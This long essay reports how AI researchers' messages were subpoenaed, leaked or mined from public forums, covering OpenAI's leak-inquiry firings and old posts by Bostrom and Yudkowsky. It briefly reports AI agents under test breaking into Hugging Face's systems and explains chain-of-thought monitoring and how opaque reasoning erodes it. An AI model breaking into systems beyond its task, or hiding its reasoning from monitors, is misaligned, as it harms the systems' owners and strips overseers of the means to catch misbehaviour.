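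In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. A senator can ask a company for documents but needs a committee's authority to compel the company to produce them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he was asking additional questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. The department did not publish the questions.

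Reports of a wider inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had appeared the day before Bonta acted, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The FTC then subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic as AI Safety Incidents Trigger Consumer Protection* (2026). Both kinds of material are relevant to the FTC's work of policing deception. "Internal documents" could include a safety researcher's warning to her manager, but it is not publicly known whether the FTC asked for individual employees' messages.

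An employee whose warning was ignored might be glad for the FTC to read it, but she would have no say. The documents belong to the company, and its lawyers, who represent the company and not her, decide what to contest. Her message would not immediately become public, because federal law exempts what companies give the FTC in such investigations from freedom-of-information requests. However, the agency can use it in a lawsuit and must not withhold it from Congress.

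## Leaked messages inside AI companies and the hunt for leakers

People inside AI companies also show messages to reporters without any legal demand. The company may then try to find the source by reading other messages that its employees thought were private.

### Dario Amodei's message about OpenAI and the Pentagon

The press has obtained at least two messages that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to his staff. In July 2025 WIRED published extracts from one in which he said Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states and acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators. The most quoted line was that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He also wrote that he was "not thrilled" about the decision and wanted purely financial investors, which makes the line less flippant than it sounds on its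 own. Anthropic went ahead, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its next funding round that September.

The other message is better documented, because The Information published it at length and Amodei addressed it publicly. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary said he would label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same evening. Within hours Amodei wrote to his staff that OpenAI's account of the deal contained "straight up lies" and that its safeguards were mostly "safety theater". He also suggested that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because he had not given Trump "dictator-style praise".

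The message came out on 4 March. Amodei apologised for its tone the next day but did not say which of its claims he now thought false. He said he had written it on a difficult day, that it was already out of date, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He kept to Anthropic's two limits on military use and said the company would challenge the supply chain label in court.

The full message was as angry as the extracts, so it was embarrassing even without a hostile reading. Some of its criticism was fair. Altman had by then admitted that OpenAI rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI had strengthened the terms on surveillance. This supports Amodei's view that the original safeguards were weak, but it does not show that anyone lied, which would depend on what Altman and his colleagues believed when they described the contract.

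### "Jacob took the group chat public"

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of social media posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, quoted a group chat among Anthropic workers that The New York Times had viewed. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote about Coxon's warning. Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and added that this was a good thing.

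The remark was a figure of speech. Coxon had published his own opinions, which his colleagues recognised from their conversations, and the article gives no sign that he released the chat. Somebody else let the newspaper see it. A reader who saw only the remark could easily mistake Coxon for the leaker.

Two messages are also weak evidence of how many people agreed. A chat about the dangers of AI will attract employees who worry about them, and people write "we've all" to friends who share their views. The reporters had better evidence from interviews. According to the longer version of their article in The Irish Times, they spoke to a dozen employees across four companies, and six people told them that workers were pressing executives for a pause. Others gave their names, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who posted that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing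 everyone within the next decade.

AI staff faced accusations that they were alarmed in private but appeared calm in public, and readers of their messages concluded that the danger was larger than the public had heard. Critics in Climategate had made nearly the opposite accusation, using climate scientists' emails to argue that the scientists had hidden their doubts and that the danger was smaller than people had been told.

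Either accusation needs to be checked against what the same people had said in public. Trenberth's "travesty" email seemed much less secret once readers found his published paper. The claim of public calm is also only partly right. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and on 12 September 2026, before the article about the group chat came out, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Many employees had gone further. Wang, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of the staff of the leading AI companies, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

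The public knew less about how widespread and urgent the worry had become. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said people had long kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming too alarmist. Anthropic and OpenAI also had reasons to avoid drawing attention to it, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public and feared that an agreement to slow down could break competition law. A critic can fairly ask why a company whose staff discuss human extinction keeps building faster, but the company's conduct would justify that question even without the chat.

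Employees had no customers to impress in the group chat, so their messages there show that some of them meant what they said about the risks of AI. This is useful evidence against the claim, sometimes made by sceptics, that AI companies exaggerate those risks to make their products seem powerful. The employees could still have been wrong, since colleagues who talk mainly to each other can become too frightened as easily as too complacent.

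### The work of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

A METR report on the Hugging Face attack shook Coxon. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, and its main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

The dispute grew out of their work on *chain-of-thought monitorability*. Many recent AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. A person or another program can read this chain of thought for signs that the model is cheating or planning harm. Monitorability is how much the text reveals about what the model is doing, and it would fall if models did more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read.

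Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve this visibility. Wang was a co-author, as were senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the three were defending a position that had senior support in the industry. The three joined OpenAI after the paper.

A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In the summer of 2026, employees at AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

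By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to speak to him about it. It is unclear from the public record whether that permission included sending him the text.

Korbak, by contrast, was in touch with Greenblatt because METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack workspace and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Within OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders.

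### From an article about Astra to the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". He also said he was concerned about starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and wanted to read the Signal messages the researchers had exchanged with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for those chats. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal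 dates the dismissals to 1 October.

California law generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages, except those the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employee who refuses such a request may also look guilty. Using a personal phone therefore gives limited protection, even when no court or regulator is involved.

News outlets reported the dismissals almost at once. Tech Times UK published *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) on 2 October. The first reports of the leak inquiry relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI declined at first to name the three researchers, and they later wrote that they had not told the media either.

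### What OpenAI and the researchers say

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they denied giving The Information its story and said they did not know who had. OpenAI replied the next day with a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces in full. OpenAI said that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what was in their letter, but it gave no details.

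| Point in dispute | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source of The Information's article | Its statement of 9 October accuses nobody of being the source | All three deny it | Who the source was |
| Contact with outside safety organisations | The three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures | Korbak and Balesni were doing their jobs, and Balesni removed sensitive details | What information OpenAI means, and whether anyone outside received it |
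| Signal and disappearing messages | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice across Silicon Valley | What the expired messages contained |
| The motive for the dismissals | Nothing to do with raising safety concerns | The stated reasons were a pretext | How the company made its decision |

Korbak and Balesni describe slightly different explanations from OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

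OpenAI may have good reasons to say so little. It could be protecting former staff's privacy, preparing for a lawsuit, or unable to describe the secret without revealing it. But no one can answer an accusation that gives no details, and OpenAI's mention of a further breach encourages readers to imagine something serious. The company said it forgives good-faith mistakes, so it presumably thinks these were worse, but it has published nothing that would let an outsider check.

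The researchers give far more detail, but they too have an interest in how people see the matter. In their letter they mostly argue that they followed the company's norms "as they stood at the time", and they do not mention Signal. Someone can follow their team's norms and still break a written policy. The researchers also argue that they had no motive to leak, because The Information's article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, since news that one company has built an opaque model gives its competitors a reason to follow. But someone who wanted to stop such models might also have hoped that publicity would help, so the argument is only moderately strong.

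Greenblatt told The Wall Street Journal that he did not leak any confidential information to The Information and that he never gives such information to reporters. His denial addresses the suspicion that he leaked to the press, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had told him something confidential, which is the question that matters for the dismissals. All three researchers deny telling him anything confidential. METR has since hired Greenblatt, which suggests that OpenAI's suspicions did not persuade it.

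The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking than they look, because innocent people also commonly use the setting, according to Korbak. To use invented figures, if 60% of innocent people who message outside colleagues on Signal use the timer and 90% of leakers do, an investigator who initially saw a 10% chance that a particular employee was the leaker should raise it to only about 14%.

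OpenAI could still object to staff discussing a serious incident on an app it had not approved, in messages it could not review afterwards. If it expected lawsuits over the attack, it may also have had a legal duty to keep those messages. The deletion timer hurt the researchers too, because if the messages were harmless, it had destroyed the best evidence of that.

Some headlines simplified the story. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* presents one disputed reason as the whole explanation. The same article reports that OpenAI spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details. It also quotes Balesni's wish that the cause had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". His suggestion deserves more attention than it got, because investigators looking for a leaker may see guilt in ordinary behaviour, and a company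 can make that mistake without planning to silence critics.

The motives could also be mixed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni's belief that OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Even if OpenAI found a real breach of policy, its managers might have treated it more harshly because of who committed it. Establishing that would require knowing how OpenAI handled similar breaches by employees who had not criticised it.

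### Wang's separate case

Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to Greenblatt or METR. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal, but it did not, and she could not remove it herself. According to her account in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, her phone showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake.

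Wang says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to end her access, and did not share what she had read. If so, dismissal seems a harsh response to an error that the company had made likely and that she had reported. IT tickets, access logs and her message to the executive would confirm or refute most of her account. OpenAI presumably has all of these records, but neither it nor Wang has made any of them public.

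OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had no problem with the access itself. She may have meant that Wang misused what she read, or that the company objected to other conduct. OpenAI has not explained which. It also tends to discuss the three together, which makes it harder to judge them fairly, because a reader who hears about Signal chats and a leaked article may assume that Wang's offence was the same.

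### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. OpenAI had been preparing to look for leakers since at least mid-January, when it was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" after a series of stories about its internal affairs, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

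In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a document about preparing for AGI and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said that when he asked OpenAI what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and he said the company told him this was a major reason it fired him rather than just warning him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

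His case resembles Balesni's, since each man says he removed the secrets from a document before showing it to outside experts. An author is poorly placed to judge this alone, because he knows which facts his team treats as sensitive but may not know what a competitor could infer from the rest. But a company can call almost anything about its plans confidential, and an expected date for AGI is a much weaker trade secret than the design of a model.

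The main difference is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him what he had done. Outsiders could then weigh the offence against the penalty, and many thought the penalty excessive. As thezvi observes, the explanation made OpenAI look worse. OpenAI may have learned from this to explain less, which would fit its conduct in 2026. But without an explanation, employees cannot clear their names, whether they are innocent or guilty.

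### Leaks, warnings and consultation

Companies tend to use "leak" for several kinds of disclosure that deserve different responses. Someone who leaks a trade secret gives an outsider information that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as a method for training a better model. Someone who reports a danger discloses a serious risk or a false assurance to a person who can act on it, such as a director or a regulator, or to the public if they fail to act. Ordinary consultation means asking an outside expert for help, usually under an agreement about what the expert may see and repeat.

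Much of the material in these cases was not a trade secret. The Anthropic employees in the group chat expressed opinions about risk. Whoever showed their messages to a reporter may have betrayed their confidence, but revealed nothing that competitors could copy. Amodei's message about OpenAI contained information of public interest about how two companies had negotiated with the Pentagon, along with remarks that mainly embarrassed him.

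Korbak's contact with Greenblatt began as consultation, since OpenAI had agreed to METR's inquiry and assigned Korbak to it. He could still have overstepped by telling Greenblatt something outside the agreed scope. Balesni's proposal was also consultation if he had removed the secrets. Anyone with the version he sent could check most of that in an afternoon.

A fact can be both a trade secret and a warning. If a model's design makes its reasoning difficult to monitor, a researcher can hardly explain the danger fully without revealing something about that design. Whoever spoke to The Information may have disclosed a commercial secret and also told the public about a real loss of oversight. Anthropic faced the same conflict in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It excluded information about model architectures because of the risk of leaks, although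 architecture was what worried Balesni.

Researchers can sometimes report a result without revealing its cause. For example, they could say how often a monitor reading the chain of thought caught a model misbehaving, and how much that rate had fallen since the previous model. Regulators and outside evaluators would learn that oversight had weakened, without competitors getting instructions for building the model. Competitors would still learn that a more opaque design existed.

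Consultation also depends on people being willing to talk. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, and employees still at OpenAI have said almost nothing in public. Their silence fits the fear he describes, but legal advice or agreement with the company could also explain it. Even employees who think OpenAI was right would have reason to be careful, because they still do not know what the three did wrong.

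### Developments after the letter

Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. They also wanted the company to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight existed.

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. But on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, as thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes. The terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September, and all three researchers criticised them as a retreat. Balesni recalled asking colleagues during his last week why OpenAI was still haggling over access after Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good answer. By his account,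 the haggling had begun before he left, so the narrower terms do not show that the dismissals caused the retreat.

California sued OpenAI the same month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents and accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state could argue that how OpenAI treated its safety researchers is relevant to that accusation and seek the records of the leak inquiry in discovery. Those records could include whatever the investigators copied from the researchers' phones.

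## Blunt speculation on open forums

Much of the early thinking about AI risk took place on public mailing lists and forums, and most of the archives are still online, so critics of safety researchers often don't need a leak or a subpoena.

In the 1990s and 2000s, few university departments or journals cared whether machines might one day escape human control. The people who did care lived far apart and mostly had other jobs, so they argued online. Some met on the Extropians mailing list, which Bostrom's *Apology for an Old Email* recalls as an unmoderated mixture of interesting ideas and "silly, mistaken, or outright offensive stuff". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who had posted there as a teenager, started LessWrong in 2009 as a site about reasoning well. The Effective Altruism Forum followed a few years later. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible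 with a given amount of money or time, and many think reducing AI risk is the best way to do so.

Writing in public made sense for a field without institutions. A post could attract a recruit on another continent or a correction from a stranger who knew more mathematics than the author, and its date showed who had thought of an idea first.

### How people write there

Forum writers like to put numbers on their beliefs. Singal's *How To Navigate the Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* explains to newcomers that *p(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will doom humanity. A number is more specific than "a serious risk", but it means little without a date and a condition. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligent AI by 2040, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if that happens. Her p(doom) from superintelligence built by 2040 is 15%, but a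 reporter could accurately quote her 30% figure and leave out the condition.

Thought experiments are also common. The best known is the *paperclip maximiser*, an AI that destroys humanity as a side effect of single-mindedly making paperclips. The story shows that a machine could kill people without malice, but it sounds absurd out of context.

Many regulars also value bluntness for its own sake. Some declare "Crocker's rules", which means that others may criticise them without being polite. People also post half-finished thoughts so that others can point out the flaws. In *robo's Shortform*, robo (2024) called one post a "lukewarm take from the gut" and then wrote that the "Big Stupid" of "AI doomers" from 2013 to 2023 had been to answer the question of how to stop people building dangerous AI with research on how to build AI. The post argues that campaigners should prepare for the day when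 40% of the public agrees with them. A critic who quoted only the "Big Stupid" sentence could present it as an insider's admission that the field had wasted ten years.

### Bostrom's email of 1996

Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, helped make AI risk an academic subject. In 1996, as a student in London, he joined an Extropians thread about offensive ways of communicating. He praised blunt objectivity and gave as an example the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought was true. According to extracts in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, he then wrote that he had begun to doubt he would "have much success with most people if I speak like that". He said most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to illustrate what they would hear.

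In January 2023 Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. He feared that people would extract the worst parts and frame them maliciously, so he published the email himself, with an apology dated 9 January. He called the email "disgusting", said he had apologised within 24 hours at the time, and wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now". He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare was a cause of unequal outcomes, including differences in cognitive capacity. He said the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area and left it to people who knew more.

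The full email shows that Bostrom did not aim the slur at anyone, though The Daily Beast's headline, *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email*, could give that impression. It does not excuse the claim about intelligence, which he made in his own voice. In one way it makes the claim look worse, because the drawback he saw in talking like this was that people would react badly. His statement that the email never represented his views is also hard to reconcile with "I like that sentence and think it is true", unless he was disowning only the wording.

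Members of Bostrom's own movement were among his harshest critics. Habiba Banu's *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023) said that the email would have been offensive in the 1990s too, and found the apology defensive. *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* said that the apology read like damage control and that its passage about genes sounded like a dog-whistle. One commenter there could not tell whether Bostrom thought the email was wrong or only bad publicity. Others defended him. One commenter on Banu's post argued that nobody should have to lie about ambiguous evidence because of something they had said 25 years earlier in a different community.

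All of this was public as well, so a journalist could quote any of the 347 comments on four of the posts that EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page lists. The press also connected the email with Bostrom's later work. In *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, Vice noted that critics had called his concern about "dysgenic pressures" eugenicist. He had listed such pressures among possible threats to humanity in a 2002 paper, though he thought other developments would overtake them. A pattern across several texts is a fairer basis for criticism than one email, as long as the critic reports what each text concludes.

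The chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty board told students that she was "appalled and upset", according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom*. The university investigated, accepted that Bostrom's apology was sincere, and told him on 10 August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist". Bostrom added an extract from the university's letter to his apology, but the extract does not explain how the university reached its view. His *CV* shows that his Oxford posts ended in 2024, the year the university closed his institute. The email cannot be the whole reason for the closure, since the philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020.

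### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded to work on making advanced AI safe. He wrote that humanity is not going to solve that problem and should try to die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky used "death with dignity" to mean nearly the opposite of what most English speakers mean by it, which is accepting death. Several American states use the phrase for laws on assisted dying. He measured dignity by humanity's *log odds* of survival, log₂(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of survival. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit of dignity, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Giving up therefore adds no dignity, but work can add a lot even if it barely changes the probability of survival.

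Near the end of the post, an imaginary reader points out the date and asks whether the whole thing is a joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then hints that it isn't. According to an account he later endorsed, only the title and that answer were jokes. MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but he was serious about humanity's chances. Even regular LessWrong readers had to ask in the comments whether he was joking.

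In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish restated the post's claims in plain words, beginning with the claim that humanity is very likely doomed, and objected that its framing was "demotivating and depressing". He preferred the attitude of a losing card player who plays as if the one card that could save him will turn up.

An outsider can misread this post by reporting its title as the official policy of a research institute or by dismissing a sincere forecast as a prank. Yudkowsky deserves much of the blame for both errors, because he put his gravest claim under a false headline on April Fools' Day. When MIRI did change course, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* plainly described the turn from technical research towards persuading the public and policymakers.

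### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky (2023) argued to the general readers of *TIME* magazine, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, that an open letter published shortly before had asked for too little by calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large computing cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

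People often shorten this to a call to bomb data centres. A Futurism article has "bomb datacenters" in its web address and says, in its own words, that Yudkowsky wants to shut AI down "by any means necessary", though it also quotes some of his actual demands. The short version leaves out that Yudkowsky was writing about governments that had already agreed on a ban and had intelligence that someone was defying it. Without those conditions, a reader could take it as advice to anyone about any data centre today.

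The full version is still alarming. The country in Yudkowsky's example is outside the agreement, so the strike would impose other states' rule on a country that had refused it. International law normally forbids such a strike without UN Security Council approval. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that he was asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, and called for the movement to reject "naive utilitarianism".

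Whether the proposal is defensible depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. In an invented example, if a strike carries a 10% risk of a war that kills a billion people, its expected toll is 100 million. If the training run would otherwise have a 90% chance of killing all eight billion people, the strike looks worthwhile. If that chance is 1%, the expected toll from the AI is 80 million, and the strike does more harm than good even if it works perfectly. Yudkowsky's estimate was near the top of the range, so a critic who thinks the true figure is far lower can quote his policy accurately and still reject it.

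In an addendum, he argued that anyone who proposes a law should admit that it is backed by force, which is a good reason to include the sentence. A vaguer article would have proposed the same treaty and left readers to work out how states might enforce it.

The article came up again after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* cited its title and asked what moral framework could allow people who expect extinction to stop at writing opinion pieces. Yudkowsky's proposal relied on governments acting together, and a private attack on one executive would not bring that about or stop his competitors. Zvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, gave a moral answer as well: such violence would be wrong even if it worked, and nothing does more damage to the cause. (This is Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

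The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages over about two years on the open chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group. One was "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator found it ambiguous and gave him a warning. Before the attack, readers could have taken it as a call to sign a petition.

### Shrimp, families and forum accounts

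In autumn 2026, as calls to slow AI development grew, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Pentagon had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A White House memo accused the movement of wanting to save "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

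AFP does not say what the memo's writers had read, but the charge resembles one based on figures that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. DataRepublican had revived the figures in September 2026 in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a post that began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to that post, the research organisation Rethink Priorities gives 32 shrimp, or three chickens, the same "moral weight" as one human.

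The division is correct. Rethink Priorities' median estimates were 0.031 for a shrimp and 0.332 for a chicken, with a human at 1. But these are estimates of *welfare range*, the distance between the best and the worst an animal can feel. They don't compare the value of whole lives, which would also depend on how long a life lasts and how it goes. Rethink Priorities also assumed that only pleasure and pain matter, which leaves out most of what people value about families. It was extremely unsure about shrimp, for which its estimates went from zero to slightly more than a human.

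DataRepublican conceded that Rethink Priorities did not claim to be setting "absolute worth ratios", but still concluded that effective altruists "do not necessarily consider themselves to be humanity's advocates". The memo's phrase goes further than that conclusion, although the estimates do not rank shrimp above families.

Some effective altruists give money to shrimp welfare because people farm hundreds of billions of shrimp a year, so even a small moral weight for each can add up to more than a human cause. Someone who thinks charity should put people first has understood the movement but disagrees with its conclusion. Neither view is relevant to whether AI companies can control their models. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial from *The Economist* that ran in Hindustan Times, complained that the movement's critics "find it easier to play the nerd than the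 ball".

Some critics hardly quote the forum. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, lists when researchers opened their forum accounts and uses the dates as evidence of a coordinated network. The list includes people at METR and Redwood Research who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone can open an account, and having one shows an interest in effective altruism, which the researchers never hid. The article has better evidence about money, because several of the organisations share donors. Readers of the investigation are entitled to know that, but shared donors don't show that anyone planned the campaign in advance.

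Critics can also make a public text sound worse by finishing a quotation in their own words. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* says that a job advertisement for campus organisers asked for an "intuitive grasp of how to build rapport with" 18-year-olds. The reference to 18-year-olds, which makes the sentence sound sinister, is outside the quotation marks.

### Honour against public relations

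Forum members have long argued about how much this should worry them. Salamon (2021), in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, drew a distinction that people there still use. Someone who guards her honour tries to meet a fixed standard, such as always paying her debts, and to be known for meeting it. Managing public relations provides no such standard, so she has to guess which words might upset an indefinite audience and avoid them. Salamon thought that this guessing reinforces itself, makes people afraid of imagined threats and leaves them saying very little. In a later comment she wrote that she wanted a community whose members "hold their heads up" and say what they think is true.

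Her readers mostly liked the distinction, but some doubted parts of it. One accepted that there were two goals but thought people should check themselves for the fear of shadows rather than treat it as a general law. Another wished she had given examples from her own life.

Writers who wanted more care pointed out that somebody running for office has more to lose than a small research group, and that misconceptions drive away people who might have helped. One suggestion was to speak freely in private and filter official statements, but speaking freely in private looks less safe after the leaks and lawsuits of recent years. *Going too meta and avoiding controversy carries risks too* saw some merit in critics airing their impressions of the movement openly, because effective altruists could then admit good points and correct mistakes, though it added that the media already gave them plenty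 of criticism to answer.

Bostrom's case partly supports Salamon's view. His apology failed with many readers because they couldn't tell whether he was upholding a standard or limiting the damage. But his original email is a problem for her view, because he did have a standard in 1996, which was to say what he believed without regard for how it sounded. A group can defend its honour by following a code that outsiders rightly find repellent. Salamon's advice works only if the standard is a good one, and hearing from outsiders is one way to find out whether it is.

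People in this debate also tend to confuse wanting to be understood with fearing disapproval. Yudkowsky could have posted his forecast on 2 April under an accurate title without giving up any of his beliefs. In the *TIME* article, however, he needed the airstrike sentence to state the policy honestly, and removing it to avoid bad headlines would have been the kind of public relations that Salamon warned about.

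### Whether openness protects the writer

Stating a view publicly removes the news value that comes from secrecy. When The New York Times quoted a private group chat at Anthropic, the messages were newsworthy largely because employees had written them to each other. Evan Hubinger, by contrast, had posted his estimate of the risk under his own name, so a leaker had nothing to reveal about his view.

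Writing in public does not prevent controversy if the content is shocking enough. Bostrom's email had been in an archive for 26 years when it became news, and by then he was famous. The *TIME* article was public from the start.

Hostile readers do not need to steal an archive that is already public. A blogger can now search 25 gigabytes of effective altruist material without asking anyone's permission, and an archive that large will always contain some lines that read badly on their own. The writer's only consolation is that a defender can link to the rest of the thread. The climate scientists whose emails were stolen in 2009 could not do this with emails that the thief had left out.

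The same archives can also help the people who wrote them. *The Economist*'s editorial, though critical of effective altruists, credits them with predicting AI's rapid progress and says that many recent incidents resemble scenarios from their old blogs. Readers can check these claims only because the discussion was public.

Bluntness also wins some readers over. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked a year since the publication of the book of the same name, which argues its case as starkly as its title, and noted that a congressman had held up a copy in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book convinced another congressman, Greg Casar, that AI could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz shares that fear, and neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares could count the readers put off by the title.

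## Deleting, avoiding and shielding records: why these defences often fail

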